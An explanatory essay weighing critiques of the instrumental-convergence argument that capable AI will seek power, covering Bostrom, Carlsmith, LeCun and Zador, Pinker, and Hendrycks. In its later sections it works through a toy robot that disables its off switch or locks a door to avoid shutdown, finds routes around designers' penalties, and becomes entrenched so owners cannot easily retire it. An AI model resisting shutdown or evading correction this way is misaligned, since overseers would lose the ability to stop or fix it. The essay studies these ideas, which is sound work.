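# Must advanced AI seek power or pursue long-term goals? The critiques and the replies

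## The claim that capable AI will seek power, and the steps critics deny

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents (people, animals, machines or anything else that pursues goals) will tend to seek some of the same things even when their goals are very different, because a few things, such as continued existence, money, raw materials and good information, help with almost any goal. Since the late 2000s, people who worry about advanced AI have inferred from this that a capable AI system would try to gain power, at the expense of humans if necessary, even if nobody built it to do so and its goal looked harmless. Power in this debate means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes.

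The hypothesis relies on a distinction between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants because they help to achieve another goal. Someone who saves up for a flight to visit her sister wants the money instrumentally and the visit, presumably, for its own sake. A goal can also be both, as when people value their survival in itself and because they have things left to do, which most people do. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep power, whether as a means or for its own sake, though the argument about AI mostly concerns power as a means.

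Critics deny different steps of this argument. Some hold that humans want power only because natural selection made them want it, so a machine without that history would not. Others hold that advanced AI need not consist of agents with plans and distant goals, in which case the argument would not apply. How much either objection would weaken the argument depends on which step it refutes.

### From "drives" to a thesis

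Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI system with harmless goals can still be harmful. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", or tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Such a system would model its own operation and improve itself. It would turn its goals into a utility function (a rule that ranks outcomes by giving each one a number) and guard both that function and its measurements of success against tampering. It would also protect itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

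Omohundro later illustrated self-protection with a chess-playing robot, in a passage quoted in Cision's press notice *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*. A robot that chooses its actions solely for their effect on winning has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, even if it has no fear of death, because it can't win games while unplugged. The example challenges the reassurance roboticists often give nervous onlookers that they can always unplug the machine.

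In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) kept the idea but objected to the word "drive", which suggests an urge. Most people in modern societies file tax returns because trouble with the tax office would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to file taxes. His own version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is roughly that attaining any of several instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal, across many different final goals and situations. He concludes that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

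He discusses five of them, and he qualifies nearly every one:

- Self-preservation helps an agent whose final goal reaches some way into the future, since the agent can then still be there to work on it. Software that can copy itself may care little about any particular copy.
- Goal-content integrity means keeping one's present final goals, because a future self with other goals would not serve them. An agent might still change its goals on purpose, for instance to become a partner whom others can trust.
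- Cognitive enhancement improves decisions, though an agent with reliable expert advisers may have little need of it.
- Technological perfection gives an agent more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever it values, if the gain exceeds the cost of getting and learning the technology.
- Resource acquisition supplies the inputs. It may not pay for an agent that lacks cheap means of getting them, or that faces competitors as strong as itself.

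When the drawbacks of acquiring resources are small enough, though, even a modest goal offers little protection against power-seeking. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips and which always picks the action with the best expected result. After making them, it could keep rechecking the count. Each check barely raises its confidence that it has met its goal, but the agent has no better use for additional resources, so it keeps acquiring them.

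### One case about money, three claims

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's formulation contains an inference, and that one can accept its premise but reject its conclusion. He separates three claims: that power would help to achieve a wide range of goals (Goal Realization), that a wide range of intelligent agents would in fact pursue power (Goal Pursuit), and that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity (Catastrophic Goal Pursuit).

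His example is his own attitude to money. Money would help him with many of his goals, which is Goal Realization on a small scale. He also works for a salary and hopes to receive it every month, which fits Goal Pursuit. But he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, and he has no wish to control all of humanity. If Catastrophic Goal Pursuit applied to people, a wide range of them would be willing to control all of humanity. His other goals stop him, including other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. How an agent acts depends on everything it cares about, so it may not pursue something just because it would help with one goal.

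This seems right as a point of logic, and a defender of the thesis can grant it without giving up much. It is less clear how much it should reassure anyone about AI. If the man in the example had no scruples and was still certain of getting away with it, nothing would stop him from robbing the bank. The dispute then becomes whether AI systems will have something that functions like scruples and is strong enough to restrain them.

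Whether an agent seeks power also depends on how easily it can get it. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, remarks that for most people it makes little sense to devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, yet most would walk across the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Their goals are the same in both cases, but the effort required is different. An agent more capable than us might find many more easy ways to gain power. If so, its restraint while power is hard to get would be weaker evidence of how it would behave later than we would like.

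### Six premises, and where each critique strikes

Carlsmith, who wrote his analysis at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, spelled out the longer argument from instrumental convergence to existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He limits it to systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They make and execute plans using models of the world. They can also use these models to predict the effects of gaining or losing power, such as what would happen if someone tried to switch them off.

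About such systems he states six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. The labels below follow Thorstad.

| Premise | Claim | Critique that attacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | By 2070, building such systems will be possible and financially feasible. | Neither, directly |
| Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. | Planning critique |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy. | Evolutionary critique; planning critique, if short-term goals are easy to instil |
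| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and with high impact (say, over $1 trillion of damage in all). | Evolutionary critique; planning critique, if the systems have short-term goals |
| Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. | Neither, directly |
| Catastrophe | This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. | Neither |

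In discussions of these premises, "misaligned" describes a system that has goals, or behaves in ways, that its designers did not intend. Carlsmith narrows the term to unintended behaviour that comes from the system's objectives. This excludes mistakes of competence, such as a trading program misjudging a share price while trying to make money. Misalignment in his sense is more like an employee stealing from the company.

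The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun put forward the evolutionary critique in a 2019 essay, where they deny that intelligence brings a wish for power with it. If they are right, misaligned systems may do harm in many ways, but they will not typically seize power, and the power-seeking premise loses its support. The critique also weakens the case that alignment is difficult because, as Thorstad observes, defenders of that claim appeal to how hard it is to find a useful goal that power would not serve.

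Bostrom, however, accepts much of what these critics say. He opens his paper by warning against attributing human passions to machines. An artificial mind, he writes, need not care about food, injury, offspring or reputation for its own sake. He also defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He sets evolved motives aside before he argues for convergence, so showing that AI will lack them does not challenge Goal Realization. Critics still have to explain why a system that can see that power is useful would fail to act on it.

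Proponents of the planning critique deny an earlier step, that the important systems will be planning agents with distant goals. A planning agent chooses actions by predicting their consequences and comparing these with a goal. Carlsmith includes any system that comes close enough to this description for people to predict its behaviour that way, whatever goes on inside it. He counts MuZero, a program that learns a model of a board game and uses it to look ahead, but not a thermostat, or a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request without thereby promoting any objective of its own. The natural target of this critique is the incentives premise. Carlsmith concedes the premise's importance, saying he would find it a substantial source of comfort if planning systems turned out not to be uniquely useful for some of the work people want done.

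His definition doesn't specify how far into the future the agent's goals extend, so a critic could accept that companies will build planners but deny that these planners will care about the distant future. Task length and goal horizon are easy to confuse here. Task length is how long a piece of work takes, usually measured by the time a skilled human needs. Goal horizon is how far into the future an agent cares about outcomes, and an agent with a very short horizon is called myopic. A system might do a month's worth of human work on a proof and care about nothing that happens after it hands the proof in. Another might write an email in seconds to bring about an outcome ten years away.

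Theorists make the goal horizon precise with a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of an agent that moves between states by its actions and collects rewards. A reward is a number that says how good a state is by the lights of the agent's goal. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which the value of a reward is multiplied for each step it lies in the future. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on thus obtains a total value of

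R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its full value, and with γ = 0.99 for about nine tenths. A low discount factor represents myopia in the model. The best-known theorems about power-seeking concern agents that discount future rewards in this way.

### Not inevitable, unlikely, impossible

Critics and defenders often have claims of different strength in mind. Power-seeking is not inevitable if a capable system could exist without seeking power. It is unlikely if the systems people actually build probably won't seek power, and impossible if no capable system could seek power.

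Defenders and critics of the argument agree that power-seeking is not inevitable. Omohundro's definition of a drive allows for counteracting measures. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, an entry on a site where many defenders of the argument write, lists exceptions such as an AI system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, or the weaker of two systems with identical goals, which might destroy itself so that the stronger can pursue those goals alone. Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim rather than a conceptual one, and he gives a less exotic exception. A system that runs an electrical grid might, through a flaw in its objectives, plan cleverly to send electricity only to town A, yet never consider a plan that involves gaining power over anyone. Training could even favour such a system, since developers would presumably penalise every grab for power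 they observed. Carlsmith suspects that this would be "a delicate dance", because the system would always have to overlook a route to its goal that its model of the world is good enough to reveal.

A small experiment that Carlsmith describes makes it hard to argue that AI power-seeking is impossible, at least in modest forms. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek and rewarded them only for staying hidden or for spotting the other team. The agents learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place so that their opponents could not use them. It is unclear how much the agents planned, and the designers apparently wanted to see whether tool use would emerge, so the result is of little help in estimating how often a real system would do anything comparable against its developers' wishes.

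The serious disagreement is over the word "unlikely". Carlsmith himself thought it unlikely that all six of his premises were true, putting the probability at about 5 percent in 2021 and above 10 percent a year later, but he still found the risk disturbing. His fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power, which can be likely even if it is unlikely for any given system. If 500 systems each had an independent 1 percent chance of making a serious attempt, the probability of at least one attempt would exceed 99 percent. The true figure would be lower, by an amount nobody knows, because systems that share a training method would tend to fail together or not at all.

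## The argument that humans want power only because they evolved

*Don't Fear the Terminator*, which LeCun and Zador published in Scientific American in September 2019, is a short and clear statement of the evolutionary critique. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and Zador was a professor of neuroscience at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. They begin with two films. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* the ship's computer, HAL, turns on the crew to save itself, and in *The Terminator* a defence system called Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. LeCun and Zador think such stories have taught people to expect any sufficiently intelligent machine to do whatever it must to survive, including ruling over humans. They say an AI wouldn't want to take over the world.

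Their argument comes down to three premises and two conclusions:

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. It is a means, and it does not determine the goal.
2. In living things, the goals come from natural selection, which built survival instincts into even the simplest organisms. Among our often violent primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals to dominate others and to reproduce, which is why people now confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate.
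3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. So AI systems will lack the survival instinct and the drive to dominate, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.
5. So people greatly overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover.

LeCun and Zador compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal to survive but don't make it want to dominate others.

The premise about means and goals is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, so defenders of instrumental convergence don't dispute it. They can also accept most of what LeCun and Zador claim about natural selection, though *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether AI is free of selection. But the last step follows only if an evolved drive is the only thing that could lead a system to seek power, and LeCun and Zador don't argue for that. Omohundro's chess robot, for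 example, has no survival instinct but still has a reason to stop people from unplugging it.

The essay's subtitle describes the survival instinct as one "that leads to the impulse to dominate others", which implies that creatures dominate others partly because they want to survive. If so, a machine with some other reason to keep itself running, such as an unfinished task, might also come to dominate others.

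LeCun and Zador accept that AI could do harm. They expect people to turn it into weapons, mention a prediction that it may displace 47 percent of US jobs in the long run, and can imagine armies of superintelligent robots fighting a third world war. But they write that even in such a war, humans would command the robots.

### Pinker's alpha males

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, made much the same argument four years earlier in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015). He accused people who predict AI catastrophe of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He traced despots and serial killers to the effect of natural selection on testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. He also found it telling that few of these people imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate.

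Pinker qualifies this argument in *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* published in Popular Science. He writes that reasoning in human brains comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources, but "to varying degrees in different specimens". He argues that a designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos, American comic-strip creatures who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

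The wish to outrank a rival for its own sake is hard to explain without a history of competition, but amassing resources often has a simpler explanation. A hospital, for example, stocks up on drugs before winter because somebody has worked out that it will need them. Bostrom's thesis is about reasons like the hospital's. Evolution can also produce hoarding by instinct, as when a squirrel buries nuts, but that does not count against those reasons.

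In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker separates the fear that machines will want to enslave us from the newer fear that a machine will single-mindedly pursue a goal we gave it. For example, a machine told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town. He thinks such scenarios are self-refuting because they assume that designers could be brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and that an AI could rewire brains yet make elementary mistakes about what people meant. He considers the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals part of intelligence itself.

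This reply is hard to reconcile with his main argument. If being smart is not the same as wanting something, as he insists, then a machine could understand what people meant and, without making any mistake, still not want to do it. His point about testing is better, and it does not depend on evolution. In 2015 he expected slow progress and plenty of feedback, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". How reassuring this is depends on whether tests can reveal what a system would do once it had more power than it had in the tests.

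A commenter in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, complains that Pinker has debated AI for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence. This is a little unfair, since the newer fear Pinker describes is close to it. But he treats that fear mainly as a problem of misunderstood instructions, and he doesn't ask whether a system that understood its instructions might still gather power to carry them out.

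Others have repeated the argument in more general terms. Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, took up Pinker's version and blamed doomsday scenarios on a false analogy between natural and artificial intelligence. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* criticizes instrumental convergence by name. According to its summary, the thesis likens AI too closely to evolved organisms, whereas properly designed systems have goals that are conditional and under outside control. But Bostrom's argument is based on what would help an agent reach its goal, whatever the agent is made of, rather than on a likeness to organisms. The objection also assumes that the systems are properly designed, and much of the dispute is about how hard that is to do.

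### From missing drives to built-in ones

LeCun kept defending the argument after 2019, but changed it. In a social media post covered in The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, he predicted that humans would still be the "apex species" after AI had overtaken them in intelligence. He argued that people dominate others because evolution made us a social species with a hierarchy, and that some people have a stronger drive to dominate than others. He expected AI systems to be like the staff of politicians and business leaders, who are often smarter than their bosses but mostly don't want their bosses' jobs.

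On Twitter he made a stronger prediction. As Futurism's *Yann Thoughts* reports, he wrote that evolution gave humans hardwired drives for dominance or submission, and that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". He and Zador had argued only that AI would lack a drive to dominate, because natural selection, which gave humans that drive, never acted on machines. By the same reasoning, AI will also lack a drive to submit unless someone builds it in.

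By August 2025 LeCun was explicit that engineers would have to do so. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him for work on neural networks, had proposed giving AI something like a mother's instincts so that it would look after people once it was smarter than them. LeCun replied in a post that this was a simplified version of his own plan, in which a system's architecture lets it act only towards objectives that people give it, within guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists some of these guardrails, including empathy, subservience to humans, and not swinging a robot arm near people while it holds a kitchen knife. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun* quotes the post, in which he called the guardrails "the AI equivalent of instinct or drives in animals and humans".

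LeCun also observed that evolution gave people the instinct to protect their children and, as a side effect, a tendency to befriend helpless creatures of other species. This is a problem for the 2019 argument. If AI lacks our drive to dominate because it did not evolve, it lacks our evolved kindness for the same reason. A system without these drives is neither hostile nor friendly, and what it does depends on its goals and on what would help it reach them. LeCun may be right that engineers can install good guardrails, but the history of primates can't support that claim about engineering.

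His statements in 2026 rely on evolution even less. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he says it is beyond question that machines will at some point be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He compares future AI systems to a staff of research assistants and expects that "we will still be their boss". In October he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried by recent incidents such as the one in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. He said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, and that the isolated environments meant to contain them were leaky and badly designed.

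If LeCun is right about the agents, a group of AI systems broke into another company's computers without any drive to dominate, because the break-in served a task. He presents this as reassuring, since better containment would have prevented it. But we would also expect the break-in from the instrumental argument, at least if the access was useful for the task, and the lack of an evolved motive didn't prevent it.

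Later that month in Seoul, LeCun dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He added that AI improves gradually, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take charge. The first argument holds only while AI remains this limited, and LeCun expects machines to catch up with humans. It also treats intelligence as relevant to control, although he had spent years urging people to separate the two.

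### Two claims about people

LeCun and Pinker each combine two claims about people. The first is that people do not always seek power. Many advisers are content to advise, and many scientists would rather do science. The second is that when people do seek power, they do so because evolution gave them a motive to. The two claims are often treated as one, perhaps because both sound like denials that intelligence makes people want power, but they need separate evidence and support different conclusions.

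If even one person clearly does not seek power, then power-seeking is not an inevitable result of intelligence. Hardly anyone disputes this conclusion. Such exceptions are weaker evidence of how likely a machine is to seek power, because whatever holds people back may be missing in the machine.

The claim about evolutionary causes is reassuring only if it covers nearly all human power-seeking. If a fair share of it comes from people who have worked out that power would help them achieve something else, a machine that can reason might do the same. A critic could reply that evolution also produced our ability to plan, so even calculated power-seeking is evolutionary in the end. That is true, but engineers are trying to build the same ability into machines, so on this broad reading the claim no longer distinguishes humans from machines.

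### Are the power-hungry ever the smartest?

LeCun and Zador write that the people who seek positions of power are rarely the smartest among us. They give no figures, and the claim could be true even if more intelligent people tended to be more ambitious. Suppose, for illustration, that both traits follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Then only about 1 in 18 of the most ambitious 1 percent would also belong to the most intelligent 1 percent. The power-hungry would rarely be the smartest, but they would be among the smartest more than five times as often as if the two traits were unrelated.

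The observation about leaders and their staff has a similar weakness. Suppose a leader is smarter than 90 percent of a group and picks 50 advisers from it at random. The probability that at least one of them is smarter than she is exceeds 99 percent. We should therefore expect leaders to have at least one adviser smarter than they are, even if leaders are, on the whole, unusually intelligent.

Wanting power is also different from having it. According to Gizmodo, LeCun told the Financial Times that if the smartest humans wanted to dominate others, Albert Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful, and they were neither. But someone can want power and fail to get it, or get it without wanting it much. A fair test would measure intelligence and the desire for power separately, and would distinguish the desire to rank above others from the desire to get something done. Records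 of who ends up in charge can't do this, because they also reflect luck, wealth, charm and the preferences of whoever makes the appointment.

Einstein turned down an offer to become president of Israel in 1952, which fits LeCun's picture. But in 1939 he used his fame to influence President Roosevelt, signing a letter to him about uranium research because he was concerned that Germany might build an atomic bomb. We can explain this without supposing that Einstein had a lust for domination.

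Billy Perrigo's *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist* recounts his TIME interview with LeCun, who said that the smartest people do not want to dominate others. Perrigo answered that the people with an urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. LeCun replied that many very smart people, himself included, have no desire to be anyone's boss. But if Perrigo is right, most people's lack of ambition tells us little about who will run things, since a few ambitious people are enough. The same could be true of AI systems, though only if some of them have a reason to seek power. Later in the interview, LeCun said that building a goal of domination into an AI would be stupid and that nobody would buy the result. He may be right, but customers will want systems that get difficult things done, which is all the instrumental argument requires.

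### Elephants, orangutans and testosterone

In the essay, LeCun and Zador cite animals as evidence that intelligence can exist without a drive for dominance. They report that female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, whereas males live in looser groups and frequently fight, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance, although males sometimes fight over access to females. LeCun and Zador infer from these and other observations that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence.

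The elephant comparison is reasonable evidence that intelligence is not sufficient for a drive to dominate. Male and female elephants presumably don't differ much in intelligence, yet on this account they behave very differently. The comparison is weaker evidence that testosterone is responsible, because males and females also differ in what they stand to gain from a fight, and LeCun and Zador themselves explain the males' fighting by the prize. Separating the two explanations would require changing hormone levels while keeping the prize the same, or the reverse. Pinker's remark about "female lines" has the same problem. Women also found companies and run for president, and Catherine the Great took the Russian throne from her husband. A sex difference in the average wish to dominate would show at most that hormones affect how much people want power for its own sake.

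LeCun later simplified the example in his exchange with Perrigo, saying that orangutans have no drive to dominate because it would be "completely useless to them". This ignores the fighting males in his own essay, but it implies that whether animals have the drive depends on whether dominance is useful to them. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves, which he names elsewhere as species with drives like ours, live in groups where high rank can bring food or mates. Over many generations, natural selection favours whatever helps animals leave descendants, and in such groups dominance often helps.

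If LeCun's explanation is right, these animals evolved a drive for dominance because it helped them reproduce. That supports, to some degree, the idea that power is useful, but not the idea that only evolution could lead an agent to act on its usefulness. An animal needs the drive because it can't calculate how its rank will affect the number of its grandchildren. A planner that could calculate the benefits of power would not need that drive. But all these species were selected for reproductive success, so we can't infer from them whether power would be equally useful to agents with very different goals.

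### Power for the sake of something else

What matters for AI is why people seek power or turn it down, and the various reasons bear on the argument in different ways:

| What a person does | Likely reason | What it means for the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to outrank others even when nothing else depends on it | A drive to dominate | Supports the claim that evolved drives explain power-seeking |
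| Takes a position of power in order to achieve something | Power is useful as a means | Weakens "only for evolutionary reasons" |
| Declines power because getting or keeping it is too much trouble | The costs exceed the benefits | Weakens "inevitable", but is what a purely instrumental reasoner would also do |
| Declines power that would be easy to get and useful | Scruples, or other things matter more | Weakens "inevitable", and reassures us about AI only if AI has a similar restraint |

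Evidence that people want power as a means counts against the claim that they want it only because they evolved to, even if a few megalomaniacs want it for its own sake. Evidence that many people decline power counts against the claim that seeking it is inevitable, but it doesn't show that those who accept power are acting on instinct. To reassure us about AI, a critic needs examples of people who know they could easily gain useful power and still don't take it. Their reasons would also matter. LeCun's contented adviser may lack ambition, but he may also know that a coup would probably fail and that he would lose his job.

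LeCun's own career illustrates power as a means, if we take him at his word that he has no desire to be anyone's boss. He founded AMI Labs and is now its executive chairman. He told Manyika that he devotes all his efforts to building AI that learns abstract models of the world, an approach he thinks much of the industry neglects. The company gives him money, staff and a say over what they work on, and he presumably took on that power because it helps with the research.

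Money is another example. Natural selection can't have given us a specific desire for money, because people invented it too recently. We want it because we have learned what it can do. A critic could say that money only serves older desires for food, comfort and status, and for many people that is surely right. But in that case the final goals evolved and the desire for money is instrumental, and replacing those goals with others would not obviously make money less useful.

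When LeCun told Perrigo that orangutans have no drive to dominate, Perrigo replied that this is why humans are the dominant species and orangutans are not. But a drive to dominate explains rather little of what has happened to orangutans. People have cleared much of their forest to profit from timber and palm oil. Evolved motives may well lie behind the wish for profit, but they don't include a wish to dominate orangutans.

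## How an AI could seek power without an evolved drive

An AI with no evolutionary past could still come to seek power. It might work out that power would help with its task, or it might pick up human motives from the human writing in its training data. Companies might also keep copying whichever systems are hardest to get rid of. Critics have an answer to each suggestion, though some answers are stronger than others.

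### Russell's coffee robot

LeCun shared his and Zador's essay on Facebook in September 2019, and several prominent researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote that it is trivial to construct an MDP in which an agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human might switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The optimal solution includes pressing the button, Russell wrote, however small the chance that the human will intervene. He gave the agent no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct, and he called the result "a simple mathematical observation".

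Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee, and someone will switch it off first with probability p. It can prevent this by disabling its off switch, which reduces its reward by c. (Russell's robot disables the human instead, but the calculation is the same.) The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − c if it disables the switch, so it disables the switch whenever c is less than p. For example, if p = 0.10 and c = 0.02, its expected reward is 0.90 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.98 if it disables the switch.

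Russell's claim that the robot would disable its off switch "however small" the chance of an interruption holds only if doing so doesn't reduce the robot's expected reward in some other way. If disabling the switch loses 2 percent of the coffee's value and the chance of an interruption is 1 percent, the robot does better to leave the switch alone. Some loss is hard to avoid. Even if disabling the switch takes only time, a robot that discounts future rewards loses a little by delivering the coffee one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the delay loses 1 percent of the coffee's value, so the robot would disable the switch only if the chance of an interruption were above 1 percent.

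Zador's objection amounts to saying that c is large. He questioned whether killing the human is optimal, because unless the robot is omnipotent, people might retaliate or build protector robots at least as well armed as the coffee robots. He is probably right about killing people, but the robot needs only one way to stay on for which c is small. Zador himself suggested an alternative to killing when he wrote that an omnipotent robot could just as well put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that we are also trying to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off.

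Crawford (2023), an essayist on technological progress, has a better version of the objection. He grants that a disabled robot can't fetch coffee, but denies that every plan for fetching coffee must therefore include security measures. He argues that only extreme pressure to optimise would make such a modest goal dangerous, and that companies have no economic reason to apply it, because elaborate defences would be a terrible investment for such a simple task. This seems right for fetching coffee, but it is less reassuring for a long task that people are quite likely to interrupt, especially if the agent is software that can protect itself by copying a file.

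### Brakes, and the routes they miss

LeCun replied to Russell that once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself, so you can turn it off. He added that even a super-intelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to neutralise it would win if it had similar computing resources. His main reply was that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give such a machine open-ended objectives without "some safeguard terms". Cars would also kill people if they had no brakes, he argued, but nobody is stupid enough to build them that way.

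In the coffee example, a penalty easily stops the robot from disabling its switch. If the designers subtract 5 from the reward whenever the robot disables it, doing so yields 1 − 0.02 − 5 = −4.02, and the robot leaves the switch alone. Any penalty above 0.08 would be enough, because that is all the robot gained by disabling the switch.

The trouble is that the penalty covers only what the designers thought of. Suppose the robot could also lock the kitchen door, at a cost of 0.04, so that nobody can reach the switch:

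| What the robot does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 |
| Disables the switch, no penalty | 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 |
| Disables the switch, penalty of 5 | 1 − 0.02 − 5 = −4.02 |
| Locks the door, which the penalty doesn't mention | 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 |

The designers can add a penalty for locking doors, but the robot will then look for whichever remaining way of avoiding an interruption loses it the least, and will use it if the loss is less than p. The designers would have to anticipate every such way, including those that only a cleverer robot would think of. A broader penalty on anything that makes people less likely to use the switch would cover more of them, but good service also has that effect, and the designers presumably don't want to penalise it.

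Russell made a similar argument in his reply to LeCun, comparing the problem to what economists call externalities, the damage done to things that an objective doesn't mention. Richard Mallah, another participant, added that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that people have strong commercial reasons to deploy AI before it is safe enough. Russell proposed building machines that are uncertain about their objective and leave alone the parts of the world whose value is unclear to them.

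LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than hardwired objectives. He is right in the coffee example, where avoiding an interruption is worth 0.10 to the robot and the coffee is worth 1. But the robot loses only 0.02 by disabling the switch, so it still gains overall by doing so.

LeCun didn't expect designers to get everything right the first time, and said there must be a way to add new terms to a machine's objective when it misbehaves. His example was Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell answered that the example supported his own argument. He said the platform was not very smart but was extremely powerful, because it connected billions of people for hours a day, and the company had still given it the wrong objective. LeCun found this unremarkable, since people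 had noticed the bad side effects and corrected them.

Russell and LeCun are both right about Facebook. Competent people chose a bad objective, and they could replace it because the software had no plans to stop them. A capable planner might try to stop them. For the coffee robot, having its objective rewritten is much like being switched off, because in both cases the coffee may never arrive. So LeCun's method of correction works only if the machine doesn't stop people from using it, which is part of what he and Russell disagree about.

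Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, thought the debate came down to whether people can solve the problem of misaligned values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell was not. LeCun replied that if AI became powerful enough to foil our attempts to set its objectives, we could build equally powerful AI to set them. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one program (the discriminator) learns to tell real images from those made by another (the generator), and the generator improves by training against it. Bengio pointed out that discriminators tend to be biased, and that training against one that never changes doesn't work, because the generator settles on a single kind of output.

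One researcher later argued, fairly, that the participants in this exchange should have debated probabilities. Russell showed that seizing control of the switch is optimal in a world he had designed for the purpose, and LeCun and Zador described other worlds in which it isn't. Even a correct calculation for one toy example can't establish how likely it is, given the real world and the objectives that AI systems may end up with, that seeking power is optimal or that training will produce a system that seeks it.

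### Wolves, dogs and market competition

LeCun and Zador also assumed that AI systems don't go through natural selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that they will. Natural selection doesn't require DNA. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, it happens in any population where members vary, later members resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks thinks AI development will meet these conditions because companies build many different AI systems, base new ones on old ones, and drop those that do badly.

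He imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will generally do better and spread. He also imagines two systems, one easy to switch off and the other so integrated into a firm's daily operations that switching it off is a nuisance. The second is more likely to survive. Neither system has to want to survive, just as a lion that kills a rival's cubs doesn't need to know that this helps to spread its genes.

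A small advantage of this kind can add up. Suppose that each year owners retire 30 percent of the easy systems but only 10 percent of the entangled ones, and replace them by copying survivors at random. If entangled systems start at 1 percent of the population, they will reach about 11 percent after ten years and 61 percent after twenty. But if the owners disliked entanglement enough to copy an entangled system only a quarter as often as an easy one, its share would shrink. So the outcome depends heavily on who does the copying and what they want.

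The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make this their main objection in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by rarely breeding those that attack people. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks switches between a broad sense of "natural selection" that includes breeding and a narrow one that covers only blind selection. In their view, only blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures. They consider animals domesticated while people decide which of them breed, and feral once people no longer do. By this test, AI is still domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

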